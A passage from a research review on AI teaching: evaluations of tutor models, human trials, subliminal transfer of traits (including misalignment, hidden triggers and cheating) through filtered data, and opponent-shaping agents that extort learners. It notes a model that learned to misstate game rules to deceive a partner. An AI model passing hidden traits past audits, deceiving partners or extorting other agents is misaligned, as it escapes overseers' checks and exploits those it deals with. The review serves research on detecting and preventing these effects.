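Xu and colleagues asked 96 high school teachers to compare pairs of short replies, one from Sherpa and one from the untrained model. Each reply continued a real tutoring conversation to which the researchers had added a request for a particular kind of help. The teachers preferred Sherpa's reply in 728 judgements (79.6%, excluding 45 ties) and the untrained model's in 187 (20.4%). They most often said that Sherpa's guidance fitted the student's request better, though a minority found some of its explanations overwhelming. This is good evidence that Sherpa's replies look better to teachers, but it doesn't show that anyone learned more from them.

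### Two tests compared

Sherpa tests the student on the problem the teacher taught, with the teacher's words still in view. Macina and colleagues criticise TutorRL for doing the same, arguing that this rewards telling because the student can copy whatever the tutor reveals. Sherpa's first gate removes the final answer but allows everything leading up to it, so a teacher could write out nearly the whole solution and leave one calculation for the student.

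Some of Sherpa's results fit this worry. The trained teacher's first message to pass the gates raised students' accuracy by 24.7 points, compared with 4.1 points for the untrained teacher's. The trained teacher also averaged only 1.4 accepted messages per conversation, down from 2.6 before training. This may be efficient teaching, as Xu and colleagues believe, or the first message may contain a nearly complete solution. A test on a rewritten problem would help distinguish these possibilities. EDUARDO's results suggest that the choice of test problem matters, since the 27B tutor's students gained 0.46 on the problem they had discussed but only 0.29 on the new one.

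Sherpa's design has advantages too. People remember some of what their teachers tell them, so EDUARDO's test, which hides all of the tutor's words from the student, is harsh. A clear explanation or well-chosen demonstration earns no credit unless it leads the student to write something down, which may be why EDUARDO almost stopped explaining. Sherpa can earn its reward by explaining when a student needs it. Its test also separates good teachers from bad ones by 20 points, while EDUARDO's hardly separates them.

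EDUARDO needed a penalty to limit handover, whereas Sherpa did worse with a large one. When Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for messages that failed a gate, students' accuracy fell from 69.0% to 57.5%, but a penalty of 0.25 made almost no difference. Sherpa's gates already deter bad messages without a penalty, because a message that fails uses up a turn and never reaches the student. EDUARDO's student sees everything the tutor says, so without a penalty nothing discourages the tutor from giving the solution away. Both results are consistent with the view that a tutor needs some deterrent against telling, and that a single deterrent is enough.

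The designs could also be combined. A tutor could teach Sherpa's range of students and then face EDUARDO's test on a new problem.

### What a frozen student learns

In ordinary language, someone who has learned something can still do it later without the lesson in front of them. A student model with frozen weights can't do this. The researchers instead measure how much better a model answers when it can read a record of the lesson, in Sherpa's case, or only the student's half of the record, in EDUARDO's.

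Starting every conversation with the same student is still useful for training a tutor, because it makes credit easy to assign. The tutor also has to deal with genuine mistakes, since EDUARDO's student isn't told to act confused. The teaching carried over to other models to some extent. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced Sherpa's usual student, it reached 53.5% with the trained teacher and 37.5% with the untrained one.

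But a frozen student leaves out much of what makes teaching people difficult. It can't forget its notes, so the tutor has no reason to return to an idea later. It doesn't get bored or discouraged, so EDUARDO didn't learn to use encouragement, which made up 1.7% of its moves before training and 2.0% afterwards. It may also already be able to use the method it appears to learn, and only need a reminder. Trials with people would be needed to show whether a tutor that helps such a student would also help a person.

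### Trials with people

The difference between doing well with help and doing well alone is clear in human learners. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up in detail. In each of four sessions at a school in Turkey, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then sat an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so the exam was a near-transfer test, like EDUARDO's.

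Some classes practised with only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints instead of the answer. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. Both were GPT-4 with different prompts, and neither was specially trained to tutor.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than pupils with only books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, or about 27 points out of 100 instead of 32. The GPT Tutor group scored almost the same as the books-only group. GPT Tutor's safeguards seem to have prevented the harm, but its pupils' gains in practice brought no measurable benefit in the exam. Under a reward based on practice scores, both tutors would have ranked above the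 textbook.

The researchers' analysis suggests that pupils did badly because they relied on GPT Base for answers, rather than because it misled them, although it was right only about half the time. The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" Pupils also misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Rewarding a tutor for its students' satisfaction would therefore be risky too.

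Newer models did better in a much larger comparison with human tutors. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people practice tests for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. Between two tests, each person spent an hour with a human tutor, with one of 13 AI tutors, or watching unrelated videos. The second test had new questions, and everyone took it unaided. The AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or up to two extra correct answers out of 27. On average, they came within 0.6 points of the human tutors. The researchers considered the two equivalent overall, but not on the verbal questions alone.

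No group in this study practised GRE problems on its own. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, where the comparison group did practise, even students with the guarded tutor did no better in the exam. AI tutoring may therefore be much better than not studying but little better than working through problems with a book. Alternatively, the newer models may be better tutors than GPT-4 was. A study that gave one group practice problems without a tutor would help decide between these explanations.

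StudentBench also raises doubts about judging tutors by how their teaching looks. Some models whose lesson plans, exercises and conversation were rated poorly still produced gains similar to those of human tutors. The high ratings for EDUARDO's and Sherpa's replies may therefore be a poor guide to how much people would learn from them. One possible explanation is speed, since faster replies in the mathematics sessions went with more messages from the student, more correct practice and larger gains. The speeds were not assigned at random, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that EDUARDO's shorter private reasoning could matter more to learners than its style of questioning.

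The AI tutors in StudentBench were general-purpose models with short prompts. TutorRL, EDUARDO and Sherpa did not test their tutors on human learners. Northcutt and colleagues cite a 2025 trial that the makers of LearnLM ran in British classrooms, but human tutors supervised the AI.

One large trial tested a teaching policy based on reinforcement learning that chose exercises but did not conduct the conversation. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools in the first half of 2025. All the pupils had the same chatbot to help them with practice problems. Half of them got the problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm estimated what each pupil could do from their attempts and their conversations with the chatbot. It then simulated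 many possible sequences of problems, picked the most promising one, and gave the pupil the first problem in that sequence.

In a written exam with no devices allowed, the 770 pupils in the analysis scored 0.15 standard deviations higher if the algorithm had chosen their problems, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained more, about 0.22 standard deviations, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues found that pupils taught by the algorithm completed about as many problems as the other pupils, but spent more time on them and used the chatbot more to understand than to get answers. The algorithm planned several problems ahead and chose work for pupils to attempt, which is the part of teaching that EDUARDO stopped doing when it was trained on one-problem lessons.

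## Traits a student picks up from unrelated data

Tests of a teacher usually cover only the subject it teaches, but a student model can also pick up traits with no visible connection to that subject. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. The lists contained nothing about animals, but the student began to prefer owls too.

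As in other ordinary distillation, the teacher here has no teaching policy, and the trait passes on as a side effect.

### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

Researchers create the teacher by giving a language model a trait, such as a favourite animal, through an instruction or fine-tuning. The teacher then responds to prompts unrelated to the trait, such as a request to continue a list of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every response that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the original model and never sees the instruction. Because training on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, the researchers also train a control student on numbers from the original model without the trait.

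According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. It occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher that tended to give malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

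Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell which came from a teacher with the trait. This reply is convincing for lists of numbers, which can carry little meaning, but less convincing for ordinary text. In experiments on a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to hint at the trait. Later work found that people and models could often still spot subtle traces of the trait in the remaining answers.

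Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with three smaller models. In one of the largest effects, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often than the control did after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Lists of chess moves also carried preferences, though more weakly than numbers.

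Later experiments tested traits more complex than simple preferences. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that trained a teacher to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories. The system kept only the answers that another model judged safe and trained a student on them. The student answered 48.6% of a set of safety questions unsafely, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. But the training answers and the test covered the same subject, so slightly bad advice that the judge missed could explain part of the result. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students also became better at counting letters and picked up a hidden response to a trigger and a tendency to cheat on tasks, but that the effect was sensitive to the exact set-up.

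### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a network small enough to analyse. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times. The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts with the same weights the teacher had before training. It learns to match the teacher's other three outputs on images of random noise.

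The student never trained on a digit, but it recognised 55.28% of them on average, when guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. This is possible because all 13 outputs depend on the same earlier layers. Training the student to match the three meaningless outputs changes those layers, which also changes the other ten outputs.

### Why imitation can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved that this is not a coincidence, at least for one small step of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the core of the argument. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For any input,

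> teacher's output − student's output ≈ J Δ_T

The student now takes one small training step to reduce the square of this difference. With ε as the size of the step, the change in its weights is

> Δ_S = ε Jᵀ J Δ_T

To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results:

> Δ_T · Δ_S = ε ‖J Δ_T‖²

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it is never negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher's change came from a small training step that improved the teacher on some task, the student's step will generally improve the student on that task too.

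Suppose a network has two weights and one output. Raising the first weight by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 2. If the teacher's weights changed by 3 and 1, its output is higher than the student's by 3 − 2 = 1. With ε = 0.1, the student changes its weights by 0.1 and −0.2. The dot product of the two changes is 3 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.1, which is positive even though the student's second weight moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

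The product is zero if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student imitates. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different way and finds that the signal is weak when the student imitates only a few outputs.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the first step. As the student's weights change, J changes too, so later steps may not keep pointing the same way. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the direction of the steps throughout training. It agreed with the direction that improves digit recognition on about 78% of steps, but the agreement was slight. The average angle between the two directions was about 89.6 degrees, where 90 would mean no relationship.

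When Kitkana and Arora removed the slight part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, the student's accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. In this small network, the mechanism in the theorem accounts for nearly all of the effect.

The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights changed. In the best-known experiment, the teacher was only instructed to love owls, so the theorem does not directly explain the result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction and training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student's activity the same way. The paper reports a weak push of this kind in the training data.

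The theorem does not cover a teacher and student with different starting weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found that the digit experiment can still work when the student's hidden layers start from different random weights or have a different design. The student needs output layers that match the teacher's and enough meaningless outputs to imitate. When they scrambled the layer that produces the ten digit outputs, accuracy stayed at chance.

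Experiments with language models had a similar result. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal. For models from the Pythia family, the table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median rise in probability among those students.

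| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a starting point, but the effect is far weaker when they don't. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, two model families with different designs. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so they may overstate the effect in ordinary distillation.

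### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most experiments with open models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation than training all the weights. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin tables of new numbers to each large table of weights. The rank is the length of the shorter side of each thin table. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, LoRA with rank 8 trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

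Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 number lists at different LoRA ranks. The effect was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, weakened above and below them, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models.

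Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the peak at middle ranks and traced it to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, which left the low ranks undertrained because they need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared. The effect was then strongest at the lowest ranks and weakened steadily as the rank rose.

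Full fine-tuning needed more data. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with rank 1. With 500,000 different lists, the fully fine-tuned student and students of every rank acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating lists was less effective than adding new ones. Students with higher ranks showed a weaker preference after 40 passes over 10,000 lists than after two passes over 25,800.

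The claim that the effect requires LoRA is wrong. One clear success without LoRA is enough to disprove it, however many other attempts fail. Feng and colleagues' result is such a success, and Tang and colleagues found another in a small Pythia model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned students of a teacher model with a preference for cats generated images of cats more often than the original model did.

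But Feng and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, found that full fine-tuning on a small dataset passes on little or nothing. They also reported each result at the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, so their figures show how much transfer is possible, which may be more than an ordinary training run would produce.

A second disagreement is about the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found the effect only with optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues also found it with plain optimizers, and so did Feng and colleagues once they had enough different examples, so adjusting the step size for each weight is not necessary either.

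Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend heavily on context, and nobody has overturned this finding. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, using a standard opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With Qwen's usual instruction, it did so in 0.9%, below the untrained model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same instruction they had used in training, so they did not measure the effect of changing it.

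These experiments cannot show whether LoRA contributed to the original GPT-4.1 results, because OpenAI has not disclosed how its fine-tuning service worked and no longer offers it for that model.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to LoRA favouring simple changes, as do other methods that limit how far a student can change. Starting to love cats may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. This would also explain why more data strengthens the effect, because each new list makes memorising harder. In these experiments, such limits usually made a student more likely to pick up unwanted traits, although developers might expect them to protect it.

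### A trait rarely travels alone

Most of these studies check only for the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tracked 30 colours, animals or cities at once and measured how much training raised the student's probability of giving each answer. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher and set-up, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

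Zhao and Zhong found that related traits tended to rise together in all the models and kinds of data they tested, including code and worked mathematics solutions. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, in which Nief and colleagues had found no effect. Nief and colleagues looked for the animal's exact name in the student's answers, whereas Zhao and Zhong's measure can detect a change too small to alter the answer. A study that looks only for the teacher's exact trait can therefore find no effect even though the student has changed.

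Simple questions can miss the trait for other reasons too. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned their teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, about 99% of Qwen's answers about animals were valid before it was trained on a teacher's numbers, but only about half were valid afterwards.

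A teacher can pass on a trait by selecting data instead of writing it. In logit-linear selection, which Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, a model with the trait helps choose examples from an existing collection. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the chosen pairs look unrelated to the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used the method to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000. Training on them made students more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) or more misaligned, depending on the trait used for selection. This worked even when the student was unrelated to the model that helped choose the data.

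These experiments show that ordinary data can carry a trait through selection alone. They do not address the dispute over LoRA or show that selection and number lists pass on traits by the same mechanism. They resemble Saha and colleagues' experiment, in which a teacher gave its ordinary explanations but did harm by choosing which problems to explain.

### Looking for the signal in the data

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a teacher model instructed to love pandas from numbers written by the same model without that instruction. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both sets contained too many runs such as 123 and 678, so those patterns came from the task, not the instruction.

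A signal too weak to see in one list can still be clear across a whole dataset. Suppose a particular number normally makes up 1% of the numbers a model generates, and a trait raises this to 1.2%. In 100,000 numbers, it would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, and chance alone would rarely shift the count by more than about 60.

In some models, the frequencies of the teacher's numbers carry much of the trait. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers among its responses sharply reduced the effect in a small version of GPT-4.1, which suggests that the order of the numbers mattered more there. A check designed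 for one model may therefore miss the signal in another.

Rewriting the data is not a dependable defence either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students still acquired traits from paraphrased data in many set-ups, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the signal depends on such fine detail that shuffling or paraphrasing destroys it. The mitigation paper had more success with liminal training, which keeps a student's predictions close to the original model's early on and then gradually relaxes this restriction. This reduced the transfer of traits while keeping much of what the student was meant to learn. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, however, the same method lowered accuracy only from 55.28% to 48.97%, because the student caught up as the restriction relaxed.

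### Putting the hidden trait into words

Hu and colleagues tried to recover the teacher's instruction from its data. Their method, SALVE, leaves the model's weights alone and looks for the instruction under which the model best predicts the data. For an instruction s, the average prediction error is

> error(s) = H + KL(teacher ‖ model with instruction s)

H is the randomness in the teacher's responses, which no instruction can remove. KL is the divergence from the RLT's reward, and the teacher's own instruction brings it to zero. So with unlimited, unfiltered data, no instruction can do better than the one the teacher had.

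Searching through every possible text is impractical, so SALVE first replaces the instruction with adjustable numbers and tunes them until the model predicts the data well. It then has the model express those numbers in words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best help the model predict the data. On lists from a cat-loving teacher, it produced an instruction describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

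Across four animals, 18 of the 20 instructions SALVE recovered named the right animal. An earlier method that, like SALVE, asks the model to put numbers into words got 17 right, while methods that search directly for text got none right. The average error was 0.516 with Qwen's usual instruction, 0.437 with SALVE's instructions, and 0.410 with the teacher's real instruction.

SALVE also recovered teachers' preferences from data that had barely passed them on to two Llama models. Different training methods then brought out the preferences in the same models. A developer who trains one student and finds nothing wrong has therefore not shown that the data is harmless. Feng and colleagues make the same point about audits, since a dataset can have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another.

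On the data selected for sycophancy or misalignment, SALVE usually recovered a description of the trait in at least one of three runs. On randomly chosen data it almost always returned something generic, so false alarms seem rare. But the descriptions can include invented details, and one recovered from the sycophancy data included a warning about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues tested only data they knew contained a hidden trait. They warn that a single instruction may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect and miss weaker traits.

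### When the lessons look harmless

Reading a teacher's outputs may not reveal what they teach. In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores the student's text, so there may be no teacher-written text to read. Tang and colleagues removed every passage that mentioned bears or related words, yet a preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of the signal seems to lie in the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names that never appear in the text. When they left those names out of the training signal in a related experiment, transfer fell sharply, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model. Inspecting the scores as well as the text would help, but might not catch everything.

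Testing the student against a control avoids some of these problems, but the tester has to guess which trait to look for and where it will appear. A tester who used Qwen's usual instruction would have missed the student's preference for wolves. A reward based on measured progress does not solve this either. SOAR's teacher and student start as copies of the same model, which is when traits pass most easily, and its reward would not detect a new trait that didn't affect the student's performance in mathematics.

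According to Live Science, Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety checks also cover where models and their training data came from. They warn that if a model becomes misaligned at any point in development, it could pass the misalignment on to later versions through the data it generates, even if developers remove every obvious sign. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer who reviewed the work for *Nature*, thinks that at the largest AI companies this is more likely to happen by accident than through misuse.

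## Teaching another learner for the teacher's own benefit

A teacher can deliberately change a student for its own gain. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions for their effect on how another agent will learn, and it is rewarded only for its own score. The other agent is called the opponent, even in games where both can do well. It is in effect a student, though it isn't told this.

### Learning to reciprocate

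Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced this approach with a method called LOLA. They tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player's points depend on both choices:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 |

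Cooperating always lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the other player's by two. In a single round, defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get −2 each, while two who cooperate get −1 each. Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice, because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against this player, always cooperating averages −1 per round, while always defecting gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round.

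An ordinary reinforcement learner, which the literature calls naive, treats the other player's policy as fixed. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two agents and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards, an ordinary agent 1 adjusts w₁ to raise V₁(w₁, w₂). A LOLA agent instead adjusts w₁ to raise

> V₁(w₁, w₂ + η × gradient of V₂ with respect to w₂)

The gradient is the direction in which agent 2 would change its weights to raise its own reward, and η is its step size. LOLA therefore evaluates a policy by the score it will bring after agent 2 has learned from it.

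Suppose agent 2 cooperates at random in half the rounds. Agent 1 cooperates after 20% of agent 2's defections, and has to choose whether to cooperate after 40% or 80% of its cooperative moves. With η = 0.5, the average scores per round are:

| Agent 1 repays cooperation | Agent 1's score now | Change in agent 2's cooperation | Agent 1's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | −1.30 | −30 points | −1.84 |
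| 80% of the time | −1.50 | +10 points | −1.36 |

In the first row, cooperating raises agent 2's chance of getting two points in return by only 20 percentage points. Agent 2 gives up 1 point to gain an average of 0.4, so it learns to cooperate less. In the second row, it gains an average of 1.2 points for the same move, so it learns to cooperate more. An ordinary agent 1 compares the scores before agent 2 learns and chooses to reciprocate less, while a LOLA agent compares them after agent 2 learns and chooses to reciprocate more. Two ordinary learners each reciprocate less and less until both defect.

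In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues report tit-for-tat rates of 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for ordinary learners. The second rate seems too high, since ordinary learners would have averaged about −1.8 if a fifth of the pairs had cooperated this way. When the agents had to estimate gradients from play instead of calculating them exactly, LOLA averaged −1.17. LOLA's objective doesn't reward fairness, so the agents learned to reciprocate only because it increased their own reward.

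### Shaping a learner that cannot shape back

LOLA accounts for only one of its opponent's learning steps. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes M-FOS, which plans across 100 of them. It treats each whole game as one move in a larger game. M-FOS picks a policy, the opponent plays against it and learns, and then M-FOS picks its next policy. Its reward is its total score over all the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS receives both players' current policies as input, but it doesn't need information about how the opponent learns.

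The table compares average scores in the two studies, which used the same points. The first three rows come from Foerster and colleagues, and the rest come from Lu and colleagues.

| Agents | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| M-FOS and an ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
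| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA made the ordinary learner better off than it would have been with another ordinary learner, although LOLA took the larger share. M-FOS left it worse off, with a score of −2.14, which is below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS starts with something like tit-for-tat until its opponent is fairly cooperative, then switches between plain defection and a policy that rewards cooperation just enough to revive it. The ordinary learner changes in small steps, so it keeps adapting to a policy that M-FOS has already dropped.

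A learner that adapts instantly can still lose out to extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player who considers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores. An extortioner might ensure that its score always exceeds −2 by twice as much as the other player's does. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner scores −0.8 and the other player scores −1.4. Cooperating is still the other player's best reply, because it would score −2 if it always defected. When Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS an opponent that saw each new policy and played the best reply to it, M-FOS learned something close to extortion and averaged −0.71.

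The result against LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two search methods and reported the better score for each opponent. One method produced the exploitation shown in the table, but with the other, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated and scored about −1.03 and −1.02.

More recent shapers need less information. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule called DUOS that uses only an agent's own experience and payoff table. By the end of 50 matches, an ordinary learner cooperated with DUOS in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When they replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4%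 of rounds.

### Experiments with language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) was the first attempt at this with language models. Both players were copies of a model with 2 billion weights, and each move was a single token such as "C" or "D". The ordinary learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after every five episodes, so its reward covered several of its opponent's updates. It was also given a running count of past outcomes.

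They used several games. In Chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and both suffer badly if neither does. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer because it doesn't depend on the other player. The table gives points per round, and higher is better. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points.

| Game | Each player, no shaping | Shaper | Opponent |
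|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the opponent ended up cooperating almost every time while the shaper defected. The shaper started out fairly cooperative, sharply reduced its cooperation, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating altogether. The opponent could have earned at least 1 point per round by defecting. It may not have learned this because it almost always cooperated and so had little experience of defecting.

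The two versions of the prisoner's dilemma used the same shaping method and the same payoffs for the opponent, but the second raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The opponent's score rose from 0.10 to 2.86, so whether the opponent benefited depended on the shaper's payoff. It is not yet known whether a shaper could have such complete control over larger models that do more than choose between two tokens.

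*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studied models that also talk to each other. Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model tested greedy. In one game, two players divide coins after exchanging messages, and a round of rock, paper, scissors decides which player values the coins more. A 7B model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B learned to misstate the rules, for example by saying that scissors beat rock. The larger model, running with low reasoning effort, gave up coins it should have kept. The smaller model exploited the larger one but did not shape its learning, because the larger model's weights never changed.

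Piche and colleagues then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. It encourages actions that benefit the other player if the agent has done well recently, and discourages them if it has done badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 out of the 3 points available from full cooperation, and agents trained without the shaping term averaged 1.0. When the researchers froze the agents trained with shaping and trained new learners to beat them, the learners found that cooperating scored highest.

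In the coin game, agents trained with this method took more than their share from partners that cooperated unconditionally, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

### When both sides gain

Shaping helps both sides when the shaper can't do well unless its opponent does too, as in Stag Hunt. It can also help both sides in the prisoner's dilemma if each player can shape the other. An extortioner pushes its opponent to cooperate more, so two extortioners push each other towards cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that shapers learned to cooperate with each other only in groups that also included ordinary learners. Extorting the ordinary learners gave the shapers a reason to move away from constant defection.

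Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, broke this process into steps. They first trained an agent against many random strategies, so that it learned to infer its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to extort it. When they trained two such extortioners against each other, both became cooperative. Frozen weights therefore don't protect an agent from shaping if it still adapts to what it observes, as language models do. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends this argument to anything in an opponent that changes in response to the shaper, including its beliefs.

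The risk is greatest when interests conflict and only one side plans ahead. An ordinary learner may still benefit if the shaper plans only a short way ahead, as happened with LOLA, but M-FOS removed that benefit by planning further.

### The same mathematics as data poisoning

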